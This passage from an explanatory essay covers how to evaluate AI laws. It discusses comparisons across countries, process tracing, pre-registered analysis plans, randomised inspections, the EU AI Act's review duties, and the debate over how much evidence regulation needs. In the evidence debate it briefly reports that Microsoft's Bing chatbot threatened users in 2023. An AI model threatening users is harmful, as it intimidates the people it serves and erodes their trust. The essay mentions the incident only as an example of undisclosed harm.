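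Australia was a plausible control because it and the treated country had followed similar trends before the tool arrived, and their trends became parallel again once Australians had it too. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results. Australia's constitutional referendum on 14 October 2023 could have affected what Australians petitioned about, but a single event would not easily explain an effect on petition length that lasted through all eleven weeks. Corpus and colleagues also had to assume that people used outside tools such as ChatGPT equally in all the countries.

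The study measures the effect of a product, so it can help evaluate a law only when the law delayed that product. If Apple eventually releases its new Siri in Europe, an analyst could compare Europeans with users elsewhere before and after the release and estimate the benefits and harms Europeans had missed. The comparison cannot show that European regulation caused the delay, so the analyst must establish that separately before attributing the effect to regulation.

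### Following the paper trail

Researchers can use documents and interviews to examine whether a law led to a change in behavior. In this method, which social scientists call process tracing, they look for evidence of each step by which the law is supposed to work. For a rule on hiring software, a company would have to learn of the rule, test its software, find a problem, fix it and release the new version. The analyst then checks when each step happened and what reasons people gave at the time.

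Some evidence can rule the law out as the cause of a change. If a company's records show that it fixed its software in 2019, the AI Act was not the cause, because the Commission had not yet proposed it. Other evidence can strongly support the law as the cause, such as a memo in which a manager approves a new test because the Act requires it. As an invented example, suppose researchers would find such a memo at 30 percent of the companies that changed because of the law and at 2 percent of those that changed for other reasons. Finding a memo would multiply the odds that the law was the cause by 15. Finding none would lower those odds only to about 0.7 of what they were, because researchers would find no memo at most companies that responded to the law either.

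The AI Act should produce many useful records. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, describe its duties to manage risks and keep technical documentation. National authorities that suspect a violation can demand detailed documents and a copy of the system's code from the provider. Lewis and colleagues argue that the Act should at first serve as a framework for learning which measures work.

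Records that authorities obtain this way come from suspects, so they are not typical of all companies. Companies also write their compliance files to satisfy a regulator, so they have a reason to describe an old practice as a response to the new law. In public, they may instead have a reason to blame regulation for their problems. Apple blamed European regulators for the delay to Siri while it was in a dispute with them, so its statement is weaker evidence than an internal schedule from before the dispute would be.

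Process tracing works best where comparing countries fails. If a company changed a product worldwide, its records can still show whether an EU rule was the reason. The method cannot show how much harm the change prevented. It also cannot fully rule out that a lawsuit, a competitor or a better tool would have led the company to make the same change a year later anyway.

### What governments can do before a law starts

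Governments can make a later evaluation much easier, mostly by acting before the law takes effect. The first step is to measure the outcome while the old rules still apply. New York did not do this for its school ban. Chalkbeat reports that city officials admitted to having little hard data on how much schools were using AI, so nobody will be able to say with confidence how much the ban reduced that use.

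The second option is to publish the analysis plan in advance. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* recommends designing a study of a law as if it were an experiment. Before estimating anything, the researchers decide which places to study, what counts as the policy, which outcomes to measure and when the "after" period begins. Defining the policy is harder than it sounds. An analyst who treats the EU's and South Korea's laws as one kind of policy has more treated places, but the result averages the effects of two very different laws. Corpus and colleagues publicly registered their plan for the Change.org study and reported where they went beyond it, so readers can tell the planned results from the later ones.

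Publishing a plan doesn't make the method right. Baker and McPhedran could have registered their 1979 starting year in advance, and Neill and Leigh would still have objected to it. Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015) systematically varied the modelling assumptions in research on right-to-carry laws and found that the estimated effects changed substantially. A government that commissions one team is likely to get one answer from a wide range. If it gives several independent teams the same data and has each publish a plan first, it will see early how much the answer depends on the teams' choices. The teams could still all make the same mistaken assumption or rely on the same badly recorded outcome.

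The third step is to randomise part of the enforcement. A government can seldom apply a national law to only half the country, but it could choose by lottery which companies to inspect first, since no agency can inspect them all at once. Suppose 600 companies use high-risk hiring software, and inspectors visit a random 300 in the first year. A year later, 50 percent of the inspected companies have complete risk files, compared with 40 percent of the others. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 10 is fairly good evidence that inspections lead more companies to complete their files. In a small member state with 60 such companies, chance would typically produce a difference of about 13 points, so small states would need to pool their results.

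Random inspections also show how many companies break the rules, because a random sample represents all companies. Inspectors who mostly follow up complaints see an unrepresentative selection.

When many employers buy their hiring software from the same vendor, fixing the product after one customer's inspection fixes it for the uninspected customers too. The agency should then draw lots among vendors instead of employers, though there will be fewer vendors to draw from. Agencies could also randomise guidance, for example by offering free advice to randomly chosen small companies a year before the rest. This is easier to defend as fair when the agency can't advise everyone immediately.

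These experiments estimate the effect of inspections or advice under a law that applies to everyone. They don't measure what would happen without the law, because the uninspected companies also know about it and may be complying for fear of a later inspection. An agency could study that fear by telling one random group of companies that it will inspect one in ten of them, and another group that it will inspect half.

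### Do AI laws require an evaluation?

Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report by 2 August 2028 on whether the supervision system works and by 2 August 2029 on the Act as a whole, and repeat both reports every four years.

The Commission has to look at matters such as the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed and the number of new companies entering the market. The AI Office must develop a method for judging how risky AI systems are. The article does not require anyone to estimate what would have happened without the Act, or to collect data from before the Act's duties begin.

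Legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which leaves little time to observe their effects before the 2028 and 2029 reports. The 2028 report is due the day the duties for AI in regulated products begin, and only eight months after those for hiring and similar uses. By the 2029 report, the hiring rules will have applied for 20 months, mostly to newly launched systems. The Commission will be able to say whether authorities are ready and companies are filing documents, but probably not whether discrimination has fallen.

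South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the government to draw up a new national AI plan every three years. Each new plan is an occasion to review results, but the government can write one without measuring the effect of its earlier policy.

### How much evidence should a government need?

Some researchers and politicians want lawmakers to wait for better evidence before imposing strict AI rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which opposes this view, quotes several of them. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for rules based on evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most capable AI models. The investor Martin Casado wanted to know first what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. A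 strict rule can impose large costs and may be hard to repeal even if the danger turns out to be small.

The critics' main reply is that the evidence is not neutral. Companies decide what to disclose, and *Pitfalls* gives the example of Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. A disaster that has never happened leaves no data, and a run of successes can mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on its tenth flight. Waiting for proof therefore tends to favour inaction on the risks that are hardest to study. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more research in order to delay regulation.

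The history of tobacco shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but not that people who demand it now are doing so. Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and the original article did not disclose those ties. That is a good reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not refute the argument. Their standard also applies only to highly committal policies, so there is more room for agreement than the slogans suggest.

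The most useful part of the critics' case is the distinction between substantive rules, which restrict what companies may build or sell, and process rules, which require them to document, test or report. A government that knows too little may have reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it has reason to adopt a process rule because that is how it gets the knowledge. For example, the 10²⁵ threshold uses computing power as a crude measure of danger, which would be a serious fault in a ban but is a much smaller one in a duty to test and report. Process rules still have costs, and they can distort incident counts or, like New York City's hiring law, produce very little information.

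New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, used a lack of evidence to argue for a restriction. In the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026), he justified the school ban by saying that, apart from industry-sponsored research, he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits young students. Newsom, by contrast, wanted evidence of harm before restricting AI. They disagreed about what to do until there is better evidence, and that depends partly on which mistake would be worse and how easily the government could reverse it.

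Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss ways to decide on a law without an estimate of its effect. One is breakeven analysis, which calculates how large the effect would have to be for the law to be worth its cost. Suppose a law costs €500 million a year and aims to prevent a disaster that would cost €200 billion. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.25 percentage points, or 1 in 400. If such disasters would otherwise happen about once in 20 years, the law needs to prevent only one in twenty of them. If they would happen once in 1,000 years, even a law that prevented them all would cost more than it saved. The answer therefore depends on how likely the disaster is, which may be as hard to estimate as the law's effect. Gibson and Tang think that the possibility of near-existential harm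 justifies erring on the side of caution.

Analysts can treat regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it as evidence arrives. An option to delay is valuable only if the government learns something during the delay. When the EU postponed its rules for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027, it gained 16 months in which national authorities could record how often such software rejects qualified applicants. Four of those months have passed.
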